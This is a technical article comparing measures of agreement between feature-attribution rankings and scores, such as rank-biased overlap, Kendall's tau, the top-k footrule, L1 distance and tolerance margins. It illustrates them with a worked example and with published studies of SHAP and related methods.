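Method 1 scores lower than Method 2 for every p between 0 and 1. Its swap lowers the score by p(1 − p)/2, while the swap in Method 2 lowers it by only p²(1 − p)/3. The size of the difference depends on p. At p = 0.5, Method 1 scores 0.875 and Method 2 scores 0.958.

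| Measure | Method 1 | Method 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common prefix | 1 | 2 |
| Feature agreement, k = 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Feature agreement, k = 3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement, k = 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement, k = 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Average overlap, k = 3 | 0.833 | 0.889 |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.9 | 0.955 | 0.973 |

Only feature agreement at k = 3 favours Method 1, even though Method 1's error is smaller when judged by the reference scores. All these measures use only the order of the features, so they cannot reflect that B and C are nearly tied while C and D are not.

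### Choosing k

The natural choice for k is the number of features that someone will read or act on. If a bank gives each rejected applicant three reasons, then k = 3, and Method 1 supplies the right three. Feature agreement would still be the better choice if the bank listed the reasons by importance. Rank agreement takes the order into account, but it favours Method 2, which gives the applicant a wrong reason. That is probably worse than giving two almost equal reasons in the wrong order, as Method 1 does.

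The reference scores can also show where a cut makes sense. A cut after two features separates B from C, which differ by only 0.01, so a tiny shift in either score could change which features belong in the top two. A cut after three separates C at 0.24 from D at 0.06. If the application leaves some choice of k, it is better to cut at a wide gap. The tester should choose k before seeing the methods' results, because in this example choosing between k = 2 and k = 3 afterwards could make either method win.

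The choice of k can change the size of a method's lead even when the same method wins. Sharma and colleagues trained a random forest to predict how long database queries take. They then altered one of three known settings, such as the amount of available memory, and looked for the feature whose attribution changed most. TreeInterpreter ranked the altered setting first in 82% of cases on average, and SHAP in 61%. When any place in the top three counted as correct, the figures were 97% and 86%, so the lead fell from 21 percentage points to 11. The result for k = 1 is the relevant one for a system that automatically resets the top-ranked setting, while an engineer willing to check three settings can use the result for k = 3. The test assumes that altering a setting should change that setting's own attribution most, which may not hold if the settings interact.

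Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists, who typically looked at the top five to ten features. That range is a reasonable default for a table with fifty columns. In a table with seven columns, it would cover most or all of the features, so feature agreement would be nearly meaningless.

### Setting k separately for each instance

A fixed k makes agreement hard to compare across instances of different lengths, such as sentences. Four words are most of a five-word sentence but a small part of a long one, and agreement generally rises as k approaches the number of words. In *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023) use the attribution scores to determine how many words to select.

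One way to choose k is to treat the scores along a sentence as a curve and select its peaks. A word is a peak if it scores higher than both its neighbours and higher than the sentence average. The number of peaks is the k for that method and sentence. This rule also changes which words the method selects. A high-scoring word is left out if a neighbour scores higher, and a lower-scoring word can be included if it is a peak.

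Two methods may now select different numbers of words, so feature agreement with a single k no longer applies. Kamp and colleagues use a measure called agreement@k. For each word, they calculate the share of the compared methods that selected it, then average these shares over all words that at least one method selected. With two methods and the same k, this equals k/(2k − m), where m is the number of shared words. Two selections with no shared words therefore score 1/2, compared with 0 for feature agreement. In the running example, Method 1 would score 2/3 against the reference at k = 2, where its feature agreement was 1/2.

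Kamp and colleagues applied six attribution methods to DistilBERT, a small language model they had trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentence pairs came from the e-SNLI dataset and averaged 21 tokens (words or pieces of words). A version of SHAP produced an average of 4.5 peaks per pair, and integrated gradients produced 7.3. Human annotators had marked an average of four words.

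With fixed k, LIME, SHAP and plain gradients had the highest agreement on most comparisons. This advantage disappeared with peak selection, mainly because integrated gradients and Gradient × Input agreed better with the other methods. Some of the apparent disagreement between methods thus came from forcing them all to select the same number of words.

The gains from peak selection were small. For Gradient × Input, it improved total agreement with the other methods by 0.10 over a fixed k of 1, 0.02 over a fixed k of 4 and 0.01 over a fixed k of 5. There was no improvement over larger values of k. Part of the gain over small values of k may come from selecting more words, since agreement for these methods rises with k. Peak selection also gave results similar to those of a fixed k equal to the human average, so it is most useful when there are no annotations from which to calculate that average.

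Peak selection depends on the order of the features. That order is meaningful for words in a sentence but arbitrary for columns in a table of loan applicants, where moving a column would change the peaks. For a table, a tester could cut each reference ranking at the widest gap between consecutive scores. In the running example that gap is between C and D, so k would be 3. Because k comes only from the reference, a method can't improve its score by selecting a convenient number of features.

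### SHAP and prediction-gap rankings

Two methods can look much less alike when the measure requires their whole top-k sets to match. Gajewski, Karczmarz and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate Estimation of Feature Importance Faithfulness for Tree Models*, compared SHAP with a ranking based on how far the output moves when noise disturbs the input. For a set S of features, they define the squared prediction gap as

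PG²(x, S) = E[(f(x′) − f(x))²]

where x′ is the input x with independent random noise of standard deviation σ added to every feature in S. The top-ranked feature is the one with the largest gap on its own. The next is the feature that gives the largest gap together with the first, and so on down the list. This procedure is called greedy because it never revises an earlier choice, so it may miss the best overall order.

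They used three datasets. Red Wine Quality has 1,599 wines with 11 features for predicting each wine's quality score. California Housing has 20,640 entries with 8 features for predicting the median house value. Parkinson Telemonitoring has 5,875 voice recordings with 17 features for predicting the severity of a patient's symptoms. On each dataset they trained a single decision tree and a larger model of up to 40 boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of earlier ones. They rescaled the features to a standard deviation of 1 and ranked the SHAP scores by absolute value.

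The table gives the share of inputs for which both methods had the same top k features, with σ = 1.

| Dataset and model | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red Wine Quality, single tree | 0.419 | 0.613 | 0.506 |
| Red Wine Quality, boosted trees | 0.391 | 0.181 | 0.103 |
| California Housing, single tree | 0.712 | 0.471 | 0.504 |
| California Housing, boosted trees | 0.569 | 0.243 | 0.080 |
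| Parkinson Telemonitoring, single tree | 0.759 | 0.414 | 0.220 |
| Parkinson Telemonitoring, boosted trees | 0.368 | 0.114 | 0.031 |

The two methods ranked the same feature first in less than 76% of cases even for single trees, which are among the simplest tree models. For the boosted trees, they rarely had the same top three features.

These shares must ignore the order of features within each set, because the share for the single tree on Red Wine Quality rises with k, which could not happen if the order also had to match. The rise from 0.419 to 0.613 also means that for at least 19% of the wines the two methods chose the same top two features but ranked them in opposite orders. Only exact matches count, so two top-three sets that have two features in common count as a failure, just like two that have none. If the sets had two features in common for every input, the share would be 0 but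 feature agreement would be 2/3. The low figures for the boosted trees therefore mean that exact matches are rare, but the sets may still overlap a good deal.

The match was usually worse with less noise. At σ = 0.1, the top feature matched in only 13% of cases for the boosted trees on Red Wine Quality. A likely reason is that a tree's output changes only when a feature crosses one of the tree's thresholds. Small noise seldom pushes a feature across a distant threshold, so the gap mostly reflects features that are already near a threshold. SHAP compares the prediction with an average over the data, so distant thresholds affect it too.

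Sampling error can't explain the disagreement. Gajewski and colleagues found a way to calculate the squared gap exactly for tree models, and the version of SHAP they used does not draw random samples either. The two rankings differ because they measure different things. Neither is a reference for the other, so their low agreement does not show which is wrong.

Gajewski and colleagues' other tests were also inconclusive. As expected, the greedy rankings did better on a score based on the prediction gap itself. When the researchers removed the top features and trained new models without them, SHAP seemed to identify the important features more accurately. When they instead replaced the top features with random values, the methods did about equally well on two of the datasets, and the greedy ranking did better on California Housing at the two lower noise levels.

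### SHAP and formal scores

Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, used rank-biased overlap to compare SHAP with nuSHAP, a program that estimates the formal Shapley scores based on sufficient sets. They compared the top five features, with p = 0.5. To make the comparison fair, they recorded the inputs that SHAP sampled and had nuSHAP check sufficiency on those same inputs.

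The experiment covered 50 instances from each of ten tabular datasets and 20 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Létoffé and colleagues reprinted the results in their 2026 overview and added which model was used for each dataset, so the two papers report a single experiment. The table shows the overlap between nuSHAP's ranking and the ranking by absolute SHAP score.

| Dataset | Features | Model | Mean | Highest |
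| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| adult | 14 | logistic regression | 0.31 | 0.88 |
| corral | 6 | logistic regression | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| iris | 4 | decision tree | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| mux6 | 6 | decision tree | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| connect_4 | 42 | nearest neighbours | 0.19 | 0.77 |
| spambase | 57 | nearest neighbours | 0.42 | 0.94 |
| spectf | 44 | nearest neighbours | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| clean1 | 166 | boosted trees | 0.17 | 0.88 |
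| coil2000 | 85 | boosted trees | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| dna | 180 | boosted trees | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| MNIST | 784 | neural network | 0.00 | 0.06 |

Marques-Silva and colleagues conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two sets of scores, and they find it surprising that the overlap is never 1. The overlap probably never reaches 1 because of how it is calculated. A sum that stops at depth 5 without extrapolation can't exceed 1 − 0.5⁵ = 0.97, and for iris, which has only four features, the limit is 1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.94. The highest values for corral and iris equal these limits, so at least one instance in each dataset seems to have had identical rankings at the top.

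The claim of no correlation fits MNIST and coil2000, but hardly iris, where the mean is 0.84 out of a possible 0.94. Rankings of only four features overlap more by chance, but not enough to explain that mean. Setting p = 0.5 also makes the measure very sensitive to which feature comes first. Swapping the top two features in one of two identical rankings lowers the score by 0.5, to 0.47. The mean of 0.50 for corral could thus come from rankings that are mostly alike but often differ in their first feature.

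A nuSHAP score is never negative, so the fair comparison is with absolute SHAP scores. When Marques-Silva and colleagues ranked SHAP scores with their signs, the mean for dna was 0.17, compared with 0.43 for absolute scores. Ties may lower the results further. nuSHAP gives every irrelevant feature a score of exactly 0, so if fewer than five features are relevant, the rest of its top five is an arbitrary choice among the irrelevant ones.

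Huang and colleagues used the same p and depth to compare SHAP with their own formal scores, which count prediction-changing inputs. They also included an older formal score, based on how often a feature appears in minimal sufficient sets. On Recidivism, a dataset with 15 features, the overlap between their score and SHAP's varied widely from one instance to the next, and the overlap between their score and the older formal one varied similarly. Low overlap with one formal score is therefore weak evidence of a fault specific to SHAP, because two formal scores can also have low overlap with each other.

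One instance from Recidivism shows how much agreement depends on the measure used. Huang and colleagues' score, the older formal score and SHAP all ranked the same four features highest: age, prison violations, prior convictions and whether the crime was against property. Feature agreement at k = 4 is therefore 1 for every pair. But the three scores order these features differently, which rank-biased overlap at p = 0.5 penalises heavily. In the extreme case, two rankings with the same top four features in reverse order and the same fifth feature would score only 0.18.

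## Measures of distance between rankings and between scores

Overlap measures depend mainly on the top of a ranking. Other measures use the position of every feature or compare the scores. In the running example, the two methods get identical results on measures that use every position, but Method 1 does clearly better on distances between scores.

### Counting places and counting pairs

Spearman's footrule, which Sen et al. (2011) date to 1906, adds up how many places each feature has moved. If aᵢ is the rank of feature i in the reference and bᵢ is its rank in the method's ranking, then

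F = Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Method 1 puts B and C each one place away from their reference positions, so F = 2. Method 2 does the same with C and D, so F is again 2. With six features, the maximum footrule is 18, which a completely reversed ranking reaches.

Spearman's rank correlation squares the differences and rescales the result, so that identical rankings score 1 and reversed rankings score −1:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² / [n(n² − 1)]

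Both methods score 1 − 12/210 = 0.943. This formula is exact only when no features tie.

Kendall's measures compare the features in pairs. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same feature of the two first, and discordant if they don't. The Kendall distance is the number of discordant pairs, which is also the smallest number of swaps between neighbours that turns one ranking into the other. Kendall's tau, as defined in *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* (2021), converts this count into a correlation:

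τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / [n(n − 1)/2]

Six features make 15 pairs. Each method has one discordant pair, so each has a tau of (14 − 1)/15 = 0.867.

Pairwise rank agreement, which Krishna and colleagues also defined, is the share of feature pairs that two attributions put in the same order. Both methods score 14/15, or 0.933. Without ties, this share equals (τ + 1)/2, so the same result looks better as a share than as a tau. For example, *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) reports 56% pairwise agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME for neural networks trained on California Housing, which is a tau of only 0.12.

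Krishna and colleagues let the user choose which features to compare, whereas Schwarzschild and colleagues compare all of them. The choice of features can change which method scores higher. Among features A, B and C, Method 1 orders two of the three pairs correctly and Method 2 orders all three. Among A, C and D, Method 1 orders all three pairs correctly and Method 2 orders two.

The measures differ most in how heavily they penalise long moves. The orders F, A, B, C, D, E and C, B, A, F, D, E each have five discordant pairs relative to the reference order A to F, and so the same tau of 0.333. But the first order moves F five places, and its Spearman correlation is 0.143, compared with 0.600 for the second. Their footrules are 10 and 8. The footrule is always at least as large as the Kendall distance and at most twice as large.

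Both distances also obey the triangle inequality, which helps when the reference is only an estimate. If the footrule distance between a sampled reference and the exact ranking is at most 4, and the distance between a method's ranking and the sampled reference is 6, then the distance between the method's ranking and the exact ranking is at most 10.

### Equal counts for unequal errors

The two methods tie on all these measures because a rank shows a feature's position but not how far its score is from its neighbours' scores. Swapping B and C, which are almost equal, therefore counts as much as swapping C and D, whose reference scores differ by 0.18.

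*Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) points out that a swap of neighbouring features has the same effect on Kendall's tau wherever it occurs in the ranking, and that this is also true of Spearman's correlation. The paper also notes that one swap has less effect in a longer list. A single swap gives a tau of 0.867 with six features and 0.994 with 26, so a tester shouldn't compare taus between models with different numbers of features.

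Near-ties cause the opposite problem, in which a harmless difference produces a low score. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022) compared attribution methods on text classifiers and found that small differences between words of about equal importance produced quite different rankings, which greatly lowered Kendall's tau. One remedy is to treat near-equal scores as ties before ranking. Another is to weight some errors more than others.

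In *Generalized Distances between Rankings*, Kumar and Vassilvitskii extend the footrule and the Kendall distance with weights for positions and items. They had search results in mind, where misplacing a highly relevant document should increase the distance more than misplacing an irrelevant one. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) also uses weighted Kendall and Spearman distances to compare attributions.

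The weights should suit the purpose, because different weights can favour different methods. If each discordant pair is weighted by the product of its two reference scores, Method 1's error has a penalty of 0.25 × 0.24 = 0.060 and Method 2's has a penalty of 0.24 × 0.06 = 0.014. Method 1 looks about four times worse because its error involves two important features. If the weight is instead the gap between the two reference scores, the penalties are 0.01 for Method 1 and 0.18 for Method 2. The gaps of all 15 pairs add up to 2.74, so these penalties are 0.4% and 6.6% of the total. The gap is the better weight for judging how wrong an order is, because swapping two important features is a small error when their scores are nearly equal.

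For a global ranking, averaging ranks over many inputs can recover some of the spacing between features that ranking discards. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) ranks the regions of each image by attribution, averages each region's rank over a dataset and then correlates the averages directly. Ranking the averages again would make all neighbouring regions look equally far apart, which, according to the paper, could over-penalise small changes between nearly tied regions. For example, if B is second and C third for 52% of inputs, and the reverse for the rest, their average ranks are 2.48 and 2.52, which correctly suggests a near-tie. But if B's attribution were just 0.001 higher than C's on every input, the averages would be 2 and 3, because average ranks reflect how consistently one feature scores above another rather than by how much.

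### Long tails of unimportant features

Many models have a few important features and a long tail of features with scores close to zero. The tail can dominate any measure that weights all rank positions equally.

If five of 100 features are important, 4,465 of the 4,950 pairs of features, or 90%, lie entirely within the tail formed by the other 95. If a method ranks the top five perfectly but orders the tail at random, about half of the tail's pairs will be discordant and its Kendall's tau will be about 0.10. If a method ranks the tail perfectly but reverses the top five, it has only ten discordant pairs and a tau of 0.996. Anyone who reads only the first five features would want the first method, despite its lower tau.

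The same pattern appears in Heuss and colleagues' tests of RankingSHAP on MSLR-10k, a dataset of search results with 136 features. RankingSHAP placed the three most important features an average of 0.7 places from their reference positions, and the top ten an average of 2.1 places. Its average over all 136 features was 26.4 places, which looks mediocre next to 45.3 for random scores. The top ten account for about 21 of the roughly 3,600 places of total error, or less than 1%. The rest probably comes from features whose scores are so small that sampling noise reorders them, both in the reference and in RankingSHAP's results.

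A tail can also make agreement look too high. If two methods give many of the same features a score of exactly zero, and the software breaks ties by column order, both rankings will list those features in the same order. The tail then adds thousands of concordant pairs that result only from the column order.

### The top-k footrule

One way to limit the influence of the tail is to stop ranking after the first k features. Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar (2003), in *Comparing Top k Lists*, introduced several distances between such shortened lists, which need not contain the same items. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* builds on their work with a version of the footrule in which the top k features keep their ranks and all the others share the rank

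ℓ = (N + k + 1)/2

where N is the number of features. This is the average of the ranks from k + 1 to N. The similarity of the two lists is then

1 − Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ| / [2kℓ − k(k + 1)]

The denominator is the largest possible distance, reached when the two top-k lists share no features. Each feature at rank i in one list then has rank ℓ in the other, so each list contributes the sum of ℓ − i over its first k places. The similarity therefore runs from 0 for disjoint lists to 1 for identical ones.

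For the running example with k = 3, ℓ is (6 + 3 + 1)/2 = 5 and the largest distance is 30 − 12 = 18. Method 1 still has B and C each one place off, so its similarity is 1 − 2/18 = 0.889. Method 2 replaces C with D in the top three, which moves C from rank 3 to rank 5 and D from rank 5 to rank 3, so its similarity is 1 − 4/18 = 0.778.

Method 1 does better here because the cut falls between C and D, not because the formula takes the scores into account. With k = 2, Method 1 gets 0.583 and Method 2 gets 1. With k = 4, both get 0.917.

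The result also depends on ℓ. A tester could instead set ℓ = k + 1, which ranks a missing feature just below the list. With k = 3, Method 2's error then counts as two places instead of four, and both methods score 1 − 2/12 = 0.833. A report of a top-k footrule should therefore state both k and ℓ.

When ℓ is the average rank, it grows with the number of features. If the running example had another 94 features, all ranked below F, ℓ would be 52 for k = 3. Method 1 would score 0.993 and Method 2 would score 0.673. These are close to their feature agreement scores of 1 and 2/3, because leaving out a feature now lowers the score far more than misplacing it within the list. So when the list is short and the table has many features, the top-k footrule measures little more than the number of shared features.

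### Distances between scores

Distances between scores measure the size of an error directly. If uᵢ is the reference score of feature i and tᵢ is the method's score,

L1 = Σ |uᵢ − tᵢ|

L2 = √[ Σ (uᵢ − tᵢ)² ]

Method 1 is off by 0.02 for each of A and C, so its L1 distance is 0.04. Method 2's errors are 0.02, 0.02, 0.16, 0.09, 0.02 and 0.01, so its L1 distance is 0.32. The L2 distances are 0.028 for Method 1 and 0.187 for Method 2.

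L2 gives more weight to large errors than L1 does. One error of 0.04 and four errors of 0.01 both have an L1 distance of 0.04, but their L2 distances are 0.04 and 0.02. L2 is also less affected by a long tail of small errors. Errors of 0.001 in each of 95 tail features add 0.095 to the L1 distance, more than twice Method 1's total, but on their own give an L2 distance of only about 0.01.

The scores must be on the same scale before either distance can be used to compare methods. If Method 1 reported all its scores multiplied by ten, its ranking wouldn't change, but its L1 distance would rise from 0.04 to 9.00, far above Method 2's. Attribution methods do differ in scale. Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that some methods constrain the sum of their scores and others don't.

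Heuss and colleagues compared ordinary SHAP values and random scores with the reference on MSLR-10k, using the L1 distance divided by the number of features. The distance was 0.1746 for SHAP and 0.0005 for random scores. Yet SHAP's ranking was better than random, with an average error of 33.3 places instead of 45.3. SHAP's values are in the units of the model's document scores, while the reference measures changes in the similarity of two lists. This difference in units probably causes most of SHAP's distance.

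A small distance can also be misleading. One method in the same experiment gave a non-zero score to only five of the 136 features. Its L1 distance was 0.0004, slightly better than random, although its ranking was off by 42.5 places on average. Nearly all the reference scores are close to zero, so a method can achieve a small distance by giving most features a score of zero.

The usual way to put scores on one scale is to turn them into shares by dividing each absolute score by the sum of the absolute scores. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* similarly compares attributions as percentages and ignores whether a feature raised or lowered the output. To keep the signs, a tester can divide the signed scores by the same sum. Dividing by the sum of the signed scores is risky because positive and negative scores may nearly cancel. In the flu example, where that sum is only 0.05, this turns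 the scores into 6, 3 and −8.

A drawback of shares is that an error in one feature's score changes the shares of all the others. Suppose a method gives A a score of 0.80 instead of 0.40 and scores every other feature correctly. After conversion to shares, B falls from 0.25 to 0.18 and C from 0.24 to 0.17, so the method appears to have underrated features that it scored correctly. If both sets of scores are already in the same units, as when a fast estimate of Shapley values is compared with a slow one, it is better not to convert them.

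*Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* recommends Pearson's correlation as an alternative to Kendall's tau:

r = Σ (uᵢ − ū)(tᵢ − t̄) / √[ Σ (uᵢ − ū)² · Σ (tᵢ − t̄)² ]

where ū and t̄ are the average scores. Multiplying all of a method's scores by a positive number leaves r unchanged, so no rescaling is necessary. Method 1 scores 0.997 and Method 2 scores 0.850.

The paper argues that Pearson's correlation is the better estimate of agreement, in part because near-ties hardly affect it. The point about near-ties seems right, but the higher values it found aren't evidence in themselves, because a few large scores can dominate the correlation. For example, if the reference scores are 0.80, 0.08, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02, and a method gives the first feature 0.80 but reverses the scores of the other four, Pearson's correlation is 0.99 and Kendall's tau is −0.2. The high Pearson value is reasonable if only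 the first feature matters, but badly misleading if someone will act on the others.

Schwarzschild and colleagues show two pairs of attributions on which Pearson's and Spearman's correlations contradict each other. In one pair, the scores are almost the same and Pearson's correlation is 1, but the ranks differ greatly. In the other, Spearman's correlation is 1.00 and Pearson's is −0.83. Schwarzschild and colleagues rank scores by absolute value but calculate Pearson's correlation on signed scores. This must cause the second contradiction, because Pearson's correlation can't be negative when two sets of signed scores are in the same order.

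| Measure | Method 1 | Method 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Footrule | 2 | 2 |
| Spearman's correlation | 0.943 | 0.943 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.867 | 0.867 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.933 | 0.933 |
| Top-3 footrule similarity, ℓ = 5 | 0.889 | 0.778 |
| L1 distance | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| L2 distance | 0.028 | 0.187 |
| Pearson's correlation | 0.997 | 0.850 |

### SHAP against exact Shapley values

Two older experiments counted differences between rankings of Shapley values and related scores, and both counts are easy to misread. In 2023, Huang and Marques-Silva counted wrong pairs, meaning pairs of features that SHAP's ranking and the exact ranking put in different orders. Only 3.53% of instances had no wrong pairs, so they concluded that SHAP's rankings almost never match the exact ones.

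That figure pools six public datasets in which every feature is either 0 or 1. For each dataset, they trained a decision tree that tests a feature at most once on any path, and compared the rankings for every possible input. To make SHAP comparable with the exact calculation, they supplied SHAP with data in which all inputs were equally likely.

| Dataset | Features | Inputs | Same order | At most 4 wrong pairs | At most 12 wrong pairs |
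| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| corral | 6 | 64 | 0 | 60 | 64 |
| mux6 | 6 | 64 | 50 | 64 | 64 |
| xd6 | 9 | 512 | 0 | 64 | 434 |
| 3of9 | 9 | 512 | 63 | 452 | 512 |
| mof3710 | 10 | 1,024 | 0 | 0 | 944 |
| par5+5 | 10 | 1,024 | 0 | 301 | 1,016 |
| All | | 3,200 | 113 | 941 | 3,034 |

All 113 matches come from two datasets, mux6 and 3of9. The orders matched for 78% of the inputs in mux6, 12% in 3of9 and none in the other four datasets. The two datasets with ten features supply 64% of the inputs, so they largely determine the pooled figure. If each dataset counted equally, the average match rate would be 15%.

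Requiring an identical order is also strict. Ten features make 45 pairs, and ranking one pair in the wrong order is enough to fail. SHAP often failed, but it got at most 12 pairs wrong for 96% of the inputs in these two datasets, whereas a random order would get 22.5 wrong on average.

The count doesn't measure how serious the errors were, because a pair counts as wrong whether its exact values differ by 0.001 or by 0.3. Functions of 0s and 1s can also easily produce ties. Huang and Marques-Silva give a four-feature example in which three features each have a Shapley value of 0.11979. A tiny error in an estimate would put such features in an arbitrary order. The experiment is good evidence that SHAP's order isn't exact, but a user would need the L1 distance between SHAP's scores and the exact values to know whether to worry.

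### Shapley values against Banzhaf values

*Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models* (Karczmarz, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) compares Shapley values with Banzhaf values, which also average the change in output when a feature joins a set of others. The Banzhaf value gives every set the same weight, while the Shapley value's weights depend on the size of the set. With three features, the Shapley value gives 1/3 to the empty set, 1/6 to each set of one and 1/3 to the set of two. The Banzhaf value gives 1/4 to each of these four sets. Banzhaf values are faster to calculate for trees, but they don't generally add up to the difference between the output and its average.

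The table shows, for each model, the average number of swaps that turn the first ten features of one ranking into the first ten of the other. Any missing feature was added at the end, and a swap could exchange any two positions, not just neighbours.

| Dataset | Columns | Boosted trees | Single tree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boston house prices | 13 | 1.05 | 1.73 |
| NHANES health data | 79 | 0.34 | 4.33 |
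| Health insurance | 14 | 0.73 | 6.79 |
| Flight delays | 647 | 3.08 | 6.39 |

For boosted trees on three of the datasets, the rankings differed by about one swap or less, and Karczmarz and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of value give essentially the same explanations. The single trees don't fit that conclusion. The rankings for the health insurance tree differed by 6.79 swaps, close to the average of 7.07 for random orderings of the same ten features.

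Rounding errors may explain part of this. The single trees were allowed to grow to depths of 10 to 100. On an artificial tree whose correct Shapley values were known, rounding errors dominated the calculated values at a depth of about 50. Two programs for calculating Shapley values also gave very different scores for one prediction by the health insurance tree. The high counts for deep trees therefore don't show how much the two definitions differ.

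A ranking that is one swap away from the reference can still contain a large error. In the running example, exchanging A and F is one swap, but it puts the least important feature first and makes nine of the 15 pairs discordant. Exchanging E and F is also one swap, although their scores differ by only 0.01. By contrast, moving F to the front while keeping the others in order takes five swaps.

Karczmarz and colleagues also compared the scores. For the boosted trees, the scores differed by only a few percent of the range of the features' overall importance, and the researchers expected the order to change only among features with similar scores. These small differences are better evidence for their conclusion than the number of swaps.

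### Matching the measure to the use

| Use of the ranking or scores | Suitable measure | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone will work through every feature, and each place costs the same | Footrule | Ignores the gaps between scores |
| A feature far out of place is much worse than several slightly out of place | Spearman's correlation | A long tail can dominate it |
| Someone will ask which of two features matters more | Kendall's tau or pairwise rank agreement | Counts a swapped near-tie as a full error |
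| The same question, when near-ties don't matter | Discordant pairs weighted by the gap in reference scores | Needs reliable reference scores |
| Someone will read a short list in order | Top-k footrule | Depends on k and ℓ |
| Someone will use the scores as amounts, such as shares of a predicted risk | L1 distance, or L2 if one large error is worse than many small ones | Needs scores on one scale |
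| The scores have different units, and only their pattern matters | Pearson's correlation | A few large scores can dominate it |

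## Tolerance margins and how they change the verdict

Strict measures penalise Method 1 for swapping B and C, although their reference scores differ by only 0.01. A tester who thinks that difference is too small to matter can set a tolerance margin, δ, and accept either order for a near-tie, which is a pair of features whose reference scores differ by no more than δ. In the running example, which method wins depends on δ.

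### The tolerant prefix

A method's tolerant prefix is the longest run from the top of its ranking in which no feature comes ahead of one whose reference score is more than δ higher. If u(f) is the reference score of feature f, the length of this prefix is

T(δ) = the largest k for which u(g) − u(sᵢ) ≤ δ for every i ≤ k and every feature g that comes after sᵢ

To find where the prefix ends, the tester goes down the method's ranking and compares each feature's reference score with the highest reference score among the features below it. The prefix ends just before the first feature that falls short by more than δ. Method 1 ranks C second, above B, so C falls short by 0.25 − 0.24 = 0.01. Method 2 ranks D third, above C, so D falls short by 0.24 − 0.06 = 0.18. Neither ranking has any other shortfall.

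| Margin δ | Method 1 | Method 2 | Better method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.01 | 1 | 2 | Method 2 |
| From 0.01 to just below 0.18 | 6 | 2 | Method 1 |
| 0.18 or more | 6 | 6 | Neither |

As with k, the tester should fix the margin before seeing the results. Reporting the whole curve of T(δ) as well lets readers see where the verdict changes. Method 1 leads over a much wider range of margins than Method 2, but that alone doesn't make it better. If a difference of 0.01 matters to the user, only the first row of the table is relevant.

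A margin can also be so large that the test becomes meaningless. The highest and lowest reference scores differ by 0.38, so with a margin of δ = 0.38, even a completely reversed ranking gets a perfect score. Margins below 0.38 also raise the score that a random ranking would get.

The same margin has a milder effect on measures that count pairs. At δ = 0.01, two of the 15 pairs are near-ties, B with C and E with F. If the tester leaves them out, Method 1 orders all 13 remaining pairs correctly and Method 2 orders 12 of them correctly. The two methods tied on the strict version of this measure, and the margin separates them by only one pair.

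Floating-point error can change the verdict when δ exactly equals the gap between two scores. For example, 0.25 − 0.24 comes out slightly larger than 0.01, so a program may reject Method 1's swap at δ = 0.01. Rounding the differences before comparing them with δ avoids this.

For local attributions, a fixed margin of 0.01 is small for a prediction whose scores add up to 1 but large for one whose scores add up to 0.05. The tester can instead set the margin as a percentage of the sum of each prediction's absolute scores, and report the share of instances whose tolerant prefix reaches a given length.

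### What the margin applies to

So far the margin has applied to the reference scores. A tester could also apply it to the method's scores or to the rank positions, and the test would then ignore different errors.

| Margin on | Smallest margin that forgives Method 1 | Smallest margin that forgives Method 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference scores | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| The method's own scores | 0.01 | 0.07 |
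| Rank positions | 1 place | 1 place |

A margin on the reference scores measures how wrong an order is according to the reference, and the margin is the same for every method. This makes it the natural choice when the tester trusts the reference scores as well as their order.

With a margin on the method's own scores, a wrong order doesn't count as an error if the method gave the two features nearly equal scores. This makes sense for a user who sees the scores and would treat 0.26 and 0.25 as equal anyway. But it favors methods that give every feature about the same score. Dividing all of Method 2's scores by ten would shrink the gap between D and C to 0.007, so the method would pass at δ = 0.01 with the same ranking.

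A margin on rank positions needs no scores, which helps when the reference is only an ordered list. But like other measures based on ranks, it treats the two methods' errors alike.

A tester can also apply the margin to model error. Several models may predict almost equally well but rank the features differently, and the tester can decide how much extra prediction error to allow before ruling a model out. This margin determines which models contribute to the reference ranking, rather than which scores count as close.

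### Near-ties don't form natural groups

Some agreement measures, such as the footrule, require a rank for every feature. To use a margin with them, the tester has to group near-tied features and give each group one rank. But near-ties are not transitive. With scores of 0.30, 0.29 and 0.28 and δ = 0.01, the first score ties with the second and the second with the third, but the first and third differ by 0.02.

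The tester therefore needs a rule for forming groups. Linking every pair of near-ties would put all three features in one group. It would also put 30 features scored 0.30, 0.29 and so on down to 0.01 in one group, although the first score is 30 times the last.

*A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* uses a greedy rule that prevents such chains. It goes through the scores from the highest to the lowest and starts a new group when a score is more than τ below the highest score in the current group, where

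τ = (highest score − lowest score) / 100

With a threshold of 0.01, this kind of rule would group 0.30 with 0.29 and leave 0.28 on its own. The result depends on where the first group starts. Adding a feature with a score of 0.31 would produce the groups {0.31, 0.30} and {0.29, 0.28}, so 0.30 and 0.29 would no longer tie even though neither score had changed.

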